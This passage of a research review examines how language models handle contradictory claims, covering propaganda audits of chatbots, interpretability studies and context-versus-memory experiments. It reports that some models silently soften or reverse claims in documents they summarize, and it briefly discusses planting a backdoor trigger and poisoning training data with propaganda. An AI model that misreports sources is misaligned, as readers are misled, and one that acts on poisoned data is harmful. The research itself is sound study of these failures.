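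But the planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a rare trigger phrase, which no ordinary document contradicts. Suppose *k* planted documents give one continuation of some wording and *m* ordinary documents give another. Frequency matching gives the planted continuation a probability of

*k* / (*k* + *m*)

For a trigger that appears nowhere else, *m* is zero and the probability is 1 however large the corpus is. If 250 documents make a false claim that 1,000 others contradict, the probability is 0.20. In a corpus 20 times as large, with 20,000 documents contradicting the claim, the probability falls to about 0.01. The calculation ignores generalization between different wordings, but it shows why results about triggers are weak evidence about disputed facts and why the false claims most like a trigger are those that nobody else has written about.

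### The Pravda network

Such claims are at the centre of a dispute about pro-Russian propaganda. The Pravda network is a group of sites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and had few human readers. It writes nothing original, so its articles are not independent reports.

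NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. For each claim, it used a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt written as if by someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to Pravda articles that made the false claims, so at least 95 of the roughly 151 answers that repeated a claim had no such link. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, however.

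Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) replied in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that the main cause was a lack of other text. A data void is a topic that reliable sources barely cover, so a search finds mostly unreliable ones. They gave four chatbots 13 prompts, running each prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four used the site to support the claim.

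All 34 citations came in response to prompts about narrow claims. Five prompts taken from NewsGuard produced 14, and five that closely matched obscure Pravda stories produced 20. Three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the network had manipulated the models, its sites would have appeared in answers to all kinds of prompts.

That conclusion is too strong, because flooding the web should work best where little else exists, so manipulation and data voids can both contribute. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target such gaps, but they think Pravda's indiscriminate republishing makes this unlikely. Their 416 answers also provide much less information than answers to 416 separate questions would, because they came from only 13 prompts and each chatbot's answers were mostly consistent.

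The two audits also defined misinformation differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a false claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. NewsGuard deliberately wrote some prompts to elicit falsehoods. Alyukov and colleagues criticize it for not publishing all its prompts.

### Later audits

NewsGuard's tests that were not limited to Pravda claims found more false answers as assistants gained web search. Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site, reports that the average rate of false answers rose from 18% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. As Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains, developers had also made chatbots answer questions they would once have declined, so part of the rise may reflect fewer refusals. By January 2026, the rate was just over 28% for eleven chatbots, according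 to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

In April 2026, NewsGuard tested the free version of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, on ten pro-Kremlin claims. Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) report in *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* that it repeated false claims in response to three of 20 typical prompts. This is weak evidence for the sharp deterioration they describe, because three out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 3% and 38%. In one error, Claude confirmed that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported mass desertion by Ukrainian soldiers treated in France, and cited a Pravda site instead of the magazine, which had published no such report.

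For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index, which rates the risk of disinformation on news sites, deliberately tested topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of those answers and Mistral in 48%. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not, Mistral gave four different kinds of answer in eight attempts, from saying there was no evidence to stating the claim as fact. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that every report it had found came from Russian state media quoting the ministry. Claude's answer still counts towards the 70%, even though it traced the claim to its source as a careful reader should.

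Blocking known propaganda sites did not clearly help. With 191 sites excluded from search, the number of Claude's answers that drew on them fell from 30 of 34 to one, but about as many answers agreed with the false claim as before (10 and 13 of 34). The sample is too small to rule out a benefit, but blocking a site can't remove a claim that other sites have copied.

*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes the largest audit, which put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives when the questions were drawn from propaganda, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. By contrast, *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that the British think tank Demos studied 3,000 answers and found that about one in six supported or amplified claims from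 a different Russian outlet.

| Audit | What the questions covered | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 15 claims spread by Pravda | 450 | 34% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | Well-known and obscure Kremlin claims | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| Marchl and colleagues, 2026 | Ten pro-Kremlin claims, typical prompts | 20 | 15% repeated the claim |
| InternetUA on Demos, 2026 | Claims from one Russian outlet | 3,000 | About 17% supported or amplified the claim |
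| GDI, 2026 | Topics with little mainstream coverage | 256 | About 70% repeated the claim; 20% (Claude) and 34% (Mistral) presented it as true |
| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | Kremlin narratives | Part of nearly 90,000 | Under 10% agreed with the narrative |

These figures estimate different rates. They support a version of the data-void explanation, in which assistants usually reject well-known propaganda but are much less reliable when few other sources exist. The low rates in the largest study make it very unlikely that Pravda dominates chatbots' answers in general, but they do not show that an assistant is reliable on an obscure topic.

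### What secret training data hides

Most of these audits tested assistants that could search the web, so they reveal little about what the models learned in training. A claim's date can sometimes show whether it came from search or training. An audit NewsGuard published in March 2025 tested a claim that had appeared only that February, about Ukrainian fighters burning an effigy of Donald Trump. The chatbots that repeated it cited Pravda articles and almost certainly got it from search. For older claims, a link to a page doesn't prove that the page supplied the answer, because the model may already have learned the claim in training.

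DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training, and found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. A monthly crawl contains about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one crawl, they would make up only 0.002% of it. Their share of the text on a particular rumour could be far larger. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia articles had cited Pravda sites, which is another possible route into training data.

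A page's presence in a web archive doesn't prove that a model trained on it. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta base model, the opening of a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word. It reproduced nothing from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages. Most Pravda articles appeared after the model's training data ended, so DFRLab could not run the same test on them. The RT result shows that the model had memorized the article, but not that it had internalized the claims.

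When an assistant rejects a false claim, an outside researcher can't tell whether the developer filtered the claim out of the training data, the data contradicted it more often than supported it, post-training taught the model to reject it, or the assistant found a correction by searching. Without the corpus, researchers can't calculate what frequency matching would predict or check whether a hundred supporting pages were independent reports or copies.

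Some developers disclose more. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from the model's training data. Measuring the effect of this filtering would require training a second model on the same data with those sites left in.

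## What happens inside the network when stored answers compete

In the experiments so far, researchers use a model's answers to infer what it has learned. If a model answers 1912, training may have erased 1913 from its weights or left it there as a weaker alternative. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers examine the network's internal activity while it answers.

### Reading and changing a network's activity

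A transformer processes text in a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to these numbers twice. First, the layer's attention heads copy in information from earlier tokens, so at the end of "The museum opened in", the model can use the word "museum". Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. After the last layer, a final step turns the list at the last position into probabilities for the next token. The numbers a component produces are called its activations, and unlike the weights, they change with every prompt. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, has 48 layers with 25 attention heads each.

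A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations. If it can tell two kinds of prompt apart, the activations contain information about the difference, but the network may not use it. The information can also be trivial. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained a probe to separate four reputable news outlets from four less reputable ones. It was perfectly accurate at every layer, even the first, because it could learn the outlets' names. The logit lens, a related tool that needs no training, applies the network's final step to the residual stream partway through, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there.

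To show that an activation affects the answer, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes. They can knock out a component by setting its output to zero, patch it by substituting its activation from another prompt, or steer the model by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream. Steering can push the network into states it never reaches on its own, so patching with values from ordinary prompts usually gives better evidence of how the model normally works.

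### Both answers survive

*Where Knowledge Collides*, a January 2026 study by Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, applies these methods to contradictory training text. The researchers wrote short biographies of 2,000 invented people. For 1,000 of them, they added a second biography with a different university or employer. For example, Niels Cavalli attended the "University of Ukopnwm" in one biography and the "University of Ohfgrgr" in the other. They continued pretraining existing models on all 3,000 biographies, and trained a second copy of each model on only the original 2,000.

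The first version of the study covered GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-4B, and a revision added Llama-3.2-1B and OPT-2.7B. The researchers gave each model a biography in five wordings, each cut off where the two versions diverge, and recorded the probabilities of the rival answers.

| Model | First answer | Second answer | First answer, trained without contradictions | Each answer ranked first in at least one wording |
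|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 43.4% | 41.4% | 66.2% | 48.6% of people |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.6% | 39.8% | 65.2% | 68.6% of people |
| OPT-2.7B | 33.9% | 35.4% | 62.6% | 64.7% of people |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.6% | 37.3% | 60.3% | 66.1% of people |

In every model, the first answer received between 49% and 51% of the probability assigned to the two competing answers, so neither had overwritten the other. Frequency matching predicts this near-even split when two claims are equally common.

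GPT-2 XL favoured the first answer for some people and the second for others, although the training text gave no reason to prefer either. On average, the first answer led by only 2 percentage points, but the typical gap between a person's two answers, ignoring its direction, was 27 points. The study didn't investigate what causes these preferences.

Both answers may have survived partly because the models trained on both versions together, for 20 or 40 epochs. Zhao and Zhu's experiments with dated records suggest that a model that learned one version first and the other much later might keep less of the first. But the model that learned a false law of gravity from synthetic documents still used the true law for some requests, so an older claim can survive later training that contradicts it.

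### Where one answer gains the lead

The researchers used the logit lens to find which parts of GPT-2 XL raised the probability of the two answers. The largest contributions came from the second half of the network, and attention contributed more than the MLPs.

The researchers then patched the attention output of one layer at a time, using activations from a person with the same university or employer but no contradiction. Most patches at layer 43, one of the most influential, changed an answer's probability by less than 7.5 percentage points. Patching a layer typically moved the intended answer into first place in 10–20% of cases for universities and 5–15% for employers. The effect was weak partly because the two people differed. When the researchers instead used activations from the copy trained without contradictions as it processed the same person's biography, patching the best layer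 succeeded in 27% of cases. In Qwen3-4B, patching succeeded in up to 70% of cases.

In the revised study, the researchers also intervened on individual heads. Success rose steeply until they had included the most influential 2% of heads in Qwen3-4B and OPT-2.7B, or 5% in the other two models, and then levelled off. These percentages amount to about 60 heads in GPT-2 XL and between 20 and 26 in each of the other three models.

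These heads influence which answer the model gives, but they may not be specific to contradictions. Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to 31 models that had read a false capital, and the true and false answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network. Late layers may be where a model settles on any factual answer. Patching also can't show where the weights store either claim, because it changes activations during a single run.

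### Heads that switch roles

Most studies of network internals concern conflicts between learned knowledge and the context. Yu and colleagues (2023) observed that some attention heads promote the memorized answer and others promote the answer in the prompt. Zhuoran Jin and colleagues (2024) called these memory heads and context heads, and showed that removing heads of one type could make a model more likely to answer from the other source.

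These roles depended on the prompt. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) tested Gemma-2b, a small Google model, with prompts that either stated a false capital in one sentence or supported it with a fluent passage. The paper lists the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false capital in the one-sentence version, by 0.11 to 0.18. In the passage version, removing two of these heads lowered that probability, by 0.17 and 0.13. The disputed fact was the same in both versions, though replacing a sentence with a passage is more than a small change to the prompt.

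Interventions that worked separately could also interfere with each other. With the coherent passage, the original model gave the true capital a probability of 0.03. Removing the most useful head raised this to 0.12, removing the best three raised it to 0.24, and removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Li, Chen and Tong explain that a head's effect depends on what earlier layers have written into the residual stream, so changing one head changes the input to later ones. They got better control by choosing heads that helped in every type of conflict, recording those heads' outputs in a first run, and adding scaled copies in a second.

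The original labels therefore described what certain heads did with one kind of prompt. A head that copies a word from the context may favour the planted answer in one prompt and the memorized answer in another, without representing where either answer came from.

### Signs of conflict before the answer

Some of a model's activations differ when the context contradicts what it has learned. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) gave questions to Llama 3 8B with passages that either supported or contradicted its memorized answers. A probe on the last token before the answer did no better than chance in the early layers, but distinguished the two kinds of passage with about 90% accuracy by the 14th of 32 layers. Another probe, trained to predict whether the model would follow the passage or its memory, did best around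 the 16th layer.

The researchers infer that the model detects the conflict first and then chooses a source. The order fits that account, but a probe shows only the point at which information becomes easy to read. Without an intervention, it can't show that the signal influences the choice. The contradictions in the main dataset also come from swapping names in real passages, and those passages may look odd for reasons other than the contradiction.

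Models also register contradictions between two passages in the context. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* found that probes in Llama-3.1-8B could separate contradictory sets of passages from consistent ones for most types of conflict, with an AUC above 0.85. (AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random contradictory example above a random consistent one, so 0.5 is chance.) The signal appeared earliest for conflicts about time or ambiguous names, and later for misinformation and faulty reasoning.

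Yet the same model's activations leaned towards whichever passage came first. When several people shared a name, there were about three passages on average, but the first accounted for 69% of the measured influence on the answer. To counteract this, the researchers moved the activations towards the average of those produced by each passage alone. Accuracy on conflicts about time rose from 19.5% to 38.7%, which suggests that the imbalance had been affecting the answers. A model can thus contain a clear signal of disagreement and still give extra weight to a passage because it came first.

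*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) also found that signs of conflict could be read inside the network before the model answered. However, steering models along these signs only partly controlled whether they reported a conflict or declined to answer.

### Does anything represent reliability?

A model can give an answer high probability because the answer came from a reliable source or because it was repeated in thousands of copies. We can't tell these causes apart from the probabilities of the two universities in the invented biographies, and the biographies named no sources whose accuracy a model could have learned. For a network to represent reliability, some of its activity would have to change with the quality of the source while the claim stayed the same.

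Liao and Cao found activity of this kind in models that process images as well as text. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an Alibaba model, screenshots of the same news articles under different mastheads and asked whether each was "a credible, trustworthy news source". The log-odds of "yes" ranged from 6.3 for *The New York Times* to −4.6 for the *National Enquirer*. Across eight outlets, they correlated at 0.88 with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades news outlets. Using patching, Liao and Cao traced the effect to layers 19 to 21. A steering direction found with these eight outlets also changed the model's judgement of seven others.

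This is good evidence that a model stores something about outlets' reputations and uses it. But the question was directly about the source, so the outlet's name should affect the answer. The experiment didn't test which of two rival claims the model would favor. Reputation can also differ from accuracy, and the model rated the *Daily Mail* slightly above the *Daily Mirror*, the reverse of the professional ratings.

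Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, did test a choice between claims. They contradicted a model's knowledge either with authority ("The grass is definitely purple") or without it ("There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple"). Models followed the context much more often in the first case. The researchers had already identified a direction in the activations that distinguished high from low authority in prompts where context and memory agreed. They then exchanged the activations' values along that direction between pairs of conflicting prompts, across eight layers. If *p* is the rate of following the context and *p*′ is the rate after the exchange, they measured the effect as

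[(*p*′<sub>low</sub> − *p*<sub>low</sub>) + (*p*<sub>high</sub> − *p*′<sub>high</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>high</sub> − *p*<sub>low</sub>)

The result was 68% in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B, compared with close to zero for random directions. The formula adds the effects on both prompts, so a complete exchange would score 200%, and each prompt moved on average only 34%, 28% and 15% of the way towards its counterpart, respectively. In Llama and OLMo, the effect was not much larger than that of the most closely matched control directions.

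Directions learned from the wording of a claim also worked on prompts that varied the credibility of the source, the evidence cited or the degree of consensus. They worked less well on other subjects. On questions about materials, a direction learned from questions about colours had about 15% of the effect of one learned from materials. When a direction was transferred between questions about states and countries, it still identified high and low authority almost perfectly, but exchanging values along it had almost no effect. That test changed only one layer at a time, so changing several together might have had more effect. Probes for truth have a similar limitation. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) cites earlier work in which they transferred between similar tasks but failed on different ones.

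These models may represent how authoritative a text sounds. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) trained probes on two models with 32 billion parameters. A probe that distinguished sound from specious descriptions of research methods worked across subjects, with AUCs of 0.83 and 0.92. A probe for mathematically impossible statistics stayed close to chance, at 0.52 and 0.56. A careful reader would treat an impossible number as strong evidence against a source, even if the source described its methods well.

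The evidence is weaker still for claims learned in training. The model fine-tuned on invented newspapers grouped them internally by reliability, but nobody altered those internal representations to see whether the preferred birthplace changed too. Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that training may lead models to favor claims from more reliable sources, but reliability could affect how strongly a claim is stored without the network storing anything about its source. To test this, researchers would need to train a model on contradictory biographies from sources that differ in accuracy, then alter whatever the network stores about those sources and see whether its answers change.

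## Tests in which the prompt contradicts what the model learned

A context-memory conflict is easier to study than a contradiction in training text, because researchers can write the contradicting document themselves and put it in the prompt. The two best-known experiments of this kind seem to have conflicting results. Models often kept the answer they had learned in one experiment, but nearly always gave it up in the other.

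### Swapped names and fluent passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, fine-tuned T5, a Google model, to answer questions with the help of a retrieved passage. They then replaced the answer in the passage with another of the same type, so that in a text about the First World War the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage, and measured a memorization ratio:

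*M* = *p*<sub>original</sub> / (*p*<sub>original</sub> + *p*<sub>substitute</sub>)

Here *p* is how often the model gives each answer. The ratio excludes the many cases in which a model gave a third answer. It was 29.5% for questions in the fine-tuning data but only 1.5% for new questions whose answers did not appear there. For familiar answers, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

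Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, tested eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. Each model answered a question from memory and wrote a passage supporting its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a fluent passage supporting a conflicting answer. One such passage gave Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, with the government's website and the royal palace as evidence. When the prompt contained two passages contradicting the learned answer and none supporting it, ChatGPT kept that answer in 3.7% of cases and GPT-4 in 8.9%.

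Xie and colleagues also swapped names, and the same models then tended to keep their learned answers. A swap leaves clues to the original, as in one altered sentence where London is the capital of the United States and has the Washington Monument. The quality of the passage explains at least part of the disagreement, but the comparison doesn't show how much coherence alone matters, because the fluent passages also gave reasons for the claim.

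Fouilhé and colleagues found that replacing a bare false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens raised the probability of the false answer in all 31 of their models, by a median of 0.19. But unrelated prose had a similar effect in the larger Pythia models. When the researchers put a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model gave the false answer 93% of the time, up from 29%. The same paragraph often had the opposite effect in the Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families.

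The models in the two experiments had also used passages differently before the test. Longpre and colleagues found that T5 relied more on memory when its training passages were less likely to contain the answer. When they added training examples with swapped answers, the ratio on familiar questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. A model can learn from its training how much to rely on a passage, much as Kim and colleagues' models did with invented biographies. Some of T5's reliance on memory may therefore have been a reasonable response to unhelpful passages.

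### The three-regime proposal

Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) that studies of these conflicts disagree because they examine three different situations. In the first, the model sees only one document, and the document's quality matters most. In the second, the model's learned answer is also explicitly present, and the strength of the model's memory matters most. In the third, the user tells the model which source to use, and the model's choice depends on that instruction.

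Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. The contradicting document was a single sentence with a wrong answer. In the second regime, the model first answered from memory and then read that a new source disagreed. The table shows how often each model followed the false sentence for obscure subjects (few Wikipedia page views) and famous ones (many). The last column comes from a separate test with 100 of the questions.

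| Model | Sentence alone: obscure / famous | After answering: obscure / famous | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% / 99% | 95% / 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% / 99% | 95% / 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 97% | 96% / 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% / 94% | 64% / 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% / 72% | 85% / 54% | 51% |

The instruction had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models did so in every case the study scored, but three of them rarely used their own knowledge when told to. For Claude and GPT-5.5, the first two regimes also appear to match the predictions, since fame mattered only after the model had stated its own answer.

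The other models fit the theory less well. Llama resisted the false sentence for famous subjects even when it appeared alone, a case in which the theory predicts that fame makes no difference. Some of the false answers were absurd, such as one naming an Assyrian king as the father of the American politician Rand Paul, but Jeripity Venkata attributes most of the resistance to strong memories. Gemini's resistance barely changed with the subject's fame in the second regime, and the small effect was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included answers that took neither side.

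The experiment also didn't vary the quality of the document, so it can't test the part of the proposal meant to reconcile the two older studies. That part rests on Xie and colleagues' own comparison. Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so some of the difference between obscure and famous subjects may come from questions where a model had no real knowledge for the document to contradict.

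The boundaries between regimes are also flexible. To explain why models stop relying on memory when they read 50 to 100 supporting passages, Jeripity Venkata proposes that so much evidence turns the second regime into the first. A theory that can reclassify results this way is hard to refute. The three regimes are still a useful reminder to check what each prompt asked for before comparing studies, but the data don't support a single dominant cause in each regime.

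### Confidence and popularity

A model that answers inconsistently before it sees a document ought to give way more easily. Researchers can measure this inconsistency with semantic entropy, the variation in meaning among repeated answers:

*H* = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* ln *p<sub>i</sub>*

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of answers with meaning *i*. A model that gives 1912 nine times in ten and 1913 otherwise has an entropy of 0.33. If it gives 1912 only six times in ten, the entropy is 0.67. High entropy can be a sign of intra-memory conflict, although plain ignorance also produces it.

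Augenstein describes a test of this measure on static, temporal and disputable facts. Contradicting documents moved the models more on facts that never change than on facts that change often, even though a learned answer is more likely to be out of date when the fact changes often. Jeripity Venkata reports that in this test the model's response to the document (ignoring the sign) had a correlation of 0.27 with how changeable a fact was, 0.10 with its popularity, and 0.003 with semantic entropy, the last of which is indistinguishable from zero.

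That result counts against semantic entropy as a predictor, but it isn't decisive. The test measured how far a document shifted the model's whole distribution of answers, and the distribution may have less room to shift when the answers already vary widely. Other studies have often excluded uncertain answers. Xie and colleagues, for example, discarded questions on which a model changed its answer after reading a passage it had written to support that answer. This happened in 3.9% of cases for GPT-4 and 16.6% for Vicuna-33B.

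A subject's popularity more often predicts whether a model follows the document or what it learned, but not in every model. In Jeripity Venkata's second regime, each unit increase in the natural logarithm of a subject's page views reduced the odds of following the document by 31% to 40%. The number of revisions to the subject's Wikidata entry, a rough measure of how changeable a fact is, had no effect. However, the count covered the whole entry, so a revision to a director's birthplace counted as much as one to the disputed fact.

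Fouilhé and colleagues found that a country's frequency had a clear effect in 17 of 31 models, but almost none in Qwen3-32B, the largest they tested. They suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even rare facts firmly, or that their word counts may not match Qwen's private training data. In either case, page views and word counts don't measure how many independent sources support the learned answer.

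### How the claim is worded

In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) took 3,462 facts and wrote a false version of each in 19 ways. They analysed 16 models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. A model counted as following the false claim only if it accepted that claim and rejected the true one in a separate question, which guards against models that tend to answer "no" to everything.

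On average, false claims influenced models most when phrased as if to a child ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London"). Orders to remember the claim ranked second. Formal language, appeals to authority, suppositions and emotional appeals also did better than chance. Claims that began "My brother believes" or used "might" did worse, as did rhetorical questions and counterfactuals.

Some of these preferences make sense, since a reference book is better evidence than somebody's brother and "might" signals doubt. But a childish tone is not evidence for or against a claim. A model that answers "London" after "Suppose London is the capital of France" may also just be going along with the supposition, so the ranking doesn't distinguish between persuading the model and instructing it.

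Real documents are less tidy than these templates. Augenstein reports that models made more use of pages from fact-checking sites, probably because such pages are assertive and direct, while references to outside sources made little difference. Models also rejected retrieved documents less often than experiments with artificial ones had suggested. Those experiments may therefore overstate how often an assistant ignores what it retrieves.

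### Several passages

Xie and colleagues also varied how many passages supported each side. The table shows how often three of their models kept the learned answer on questions about people, places and works.

| Passages for / against the learned answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% | 15.8% |
| 1 / 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% | 15.8% |
| 1 / 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% | 56.8% |
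| 2 / 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% | 53.9% |
| 2 / 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% | 69.9% |
| 2 / 0 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 89.5% |

Models mostly followed the majority. When the passages were evenly split, they tended to favour the learned answer, which Xie and colleagues call confirmation bias. But under the Bayesian rule, equally reliable, independent passages on opposite sides cancel out, so a reader who picks the likelier answer should keep the learned one every time. By that standard, a rate of 65% is too low. Going from one passage on each side to two should also change nothing, but it raised the rate at which ChatGPT kept the learned answer by 20 points. Some of the added passages came from Wikipedia, so they may also have differed in quality.

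The order of the passages strongly affected some models. PaLM 2 kept its learned answer in 39% of cases when the supporting passage came first and 72% when the contrary passage came first. GPT-4's rate hardly changed. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports the opposite pattern to PaLM 2's, with models less likely to change their answers when the confirming evidence came first. It also found that models that had already read one document on each side needed more evidence to change their answers than models relying on memory alone, and that redundant documents had less and less effect.

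Repeating a single sentence also has a limited effect. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) repeated the same false or true answer up to 1,000 times in prompts to six models of up to 7 billion parameters. Some predictions changed almost immediately, some changed only after many repetitions, and some never changed. An attention head averages information from earlier tokens, using weights that sum to 1. As copies of one sentence fill the prompt, that average converges, and Hu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the model's final prediction converges too.

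Some of these models changed their answers only after many repetitions, so they were not recognizing the repetitions as copies. A reader who recognized them as copies would stop responding after the first one.

### Post-training and silent changes

Post-training changes how much models rely on the prompt rather than memory, but not in a consistent direction. Fouilhé and colleagues found that, compared with the base models, the rate of memorized answers was 13 percentage points lower in post-trained Qwen3, 21 points higher in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3, and 5 points lower in its Reasoning versions. Du and colleagues found that instruction tuning mostly made models less willing to accept a false claim, with Qwen3-8B as the main exception. The developer's choice of training data probably matters more than post-training itself.

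A model can also misreport a document that it disagrees with. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The two documents in each pair differed only in whether the claim agreed with what models believe. They asked 22 models or training stages to summarize both. Another language model graded the summaries, accepting a summary if it left the claim intact, even if it added a separate disclaimer.

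Every model reported documents less accurately when they contradicted what it had learned. The gap ranged from 4 to 32 percentage points and was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which accurately reported 67% of the contradicting documents. On subjective questions, where the models had learned no firm answer, the gap was close to zero.

Much of the change came from direct preference optimization (DPO), a post-training stage in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the preferred one. In Tulu 3 70B, an open model, the gap rose from 4 points before DPO to 31 after it. On health and other sensitive topics, the share of summaries that reversed the document's claim without notice rose from 6% to 47%. In a controlled run with a smaller model, removing safety examples from post-training reduced the overall gap only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, so those examples can't be the main cause across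 all topics.

Seven models each misreported between 37% and 46% of 328 real posts containing health misinformation. They almost never reversed a claim. More often they softened it, for instance by changing "confirmed" to "claims". The posts had no matching true versions, so these rates don't show how much of the softening happened because the posts contradicted what the models had learned.

A document may deserve doubt, but a summary tests only whether the model reports what the document says. If the model instead gives what it learned in training and doesn't mention the conflict, it misleads the reader, who will take the document as a second source for that claim.

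### What the document should change

Suppose there are two possible answers and a model gives its learned answer a probability of 0.9. A document then supports the other answer, and documents of that kind are right 80% of the time. If the document is independent of what the model learned, the odds of the learned answer fall from 9 to

9 × 0.2/0.8 = 2.25

which is a probability of 0.69. If the model had started at 0.6, the odds would fall from 1.5 to 0.375, a probability of 0.27. The same document should leave the first answer in place, with less confidence, and overturn the second. In this simple case, the model should switch whenever the document's reliability exceeds its confidence in the learned answer.

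A fixed rule gets one of the two cases wrong. If both kinds of conflict are equally common, always following the document gives the right answer 52% of the time, always trusting memory does so 48% of the time, and comparing the document with memory each time does so 71% of the time.

Always following a document amounts to giving it a reliability of 1. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) works out what a reader should do with a less reliable source, using statements about probabilities. Suppose a source reports that a coin lands heads with probability *s*, and that the source is right with probability *r* and otherwise uninformative. Before any tosses, the reader should expect heads with probability

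*rs* + (1 − *r*)/2

For *s* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.8, this is 0.82. If ten tosses then produce nine heads, the probability that the source was right rises to 0.94, and if they produce five, it falls to 0.06. A reader who had taken the statement as true would still expect heads nine times in ten.

The right value of *r* depends on where an assistant is used. A company's own price list should usually override what a model learned about its prices, but a well-supported date shouldn't be overridden by an anonymous web page. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) therefore argues that a system needs an estimate of how often its documents are wrong. In its tests, a Qwen model and a Llama model were given false passages about questions they could answer correctly without them. They gave the right answer only 8.2% and 12.0% of the time, respectively, even though the prompt allowed them to use their own knowledge.

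A model that estimates confidence and reliability well can still go wrong if it can't tell where its learned answer came from. Suppose it gives 1912 a probability of 0.9 because of a press release that many websites copied. It now retrieves two pages, each of a kind that is right 80% of the time. One is another copy of the press release, and the other is an independent page that gives 1913. The copy adds no new evidence, so the probability of 1912 should fall to 0.69. A model that treats the copy as new evidence counts the press release twice, once in its weights and once in its context. It multiplies the odds by 4 for the copy and divides them by 4 for the independent page, so the probability stays at 0.9.

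Xie and colleagues' experiment contains a similar case. In the basic test, one passage supported the model's learned answer and one contradicted it. The model itself had written the supporting passage from memory, so the passage added no new evidence. Yet models kept their learned answers much more often when they saw both passages than when they saw only the contradicting one. Nobody had told the models who wrote the supporting passage, so a careful reader in their position might have made the same mistake.

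## Tests of whether models weigh sources by reliability

To weigh the sources of two conflicting passages, a reader must notice the conflict and have some evidence about who made each claim. Recent experiments supply that evidence in the prompt, either by naming each source or by listing how often it has been right. Most use invented people and objects, so the models can't rely on an answer learned in training.

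### Whether models mention a disagreement

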